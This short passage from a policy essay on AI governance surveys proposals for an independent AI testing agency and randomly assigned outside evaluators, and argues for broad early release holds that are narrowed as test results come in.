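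In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building up their capacity to act. Rasser would make the existing testing center part of an independent agency with protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders. Anthropic suggests pooling funding for outside evaluators and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers, so that companies can't choose the most lenient. All of this would take time. Until then, an authority that can't tell how far a danger extends should hold more of the release at first and narrow the order as test results arrive, even though some early holds will turn out to have been too wide.
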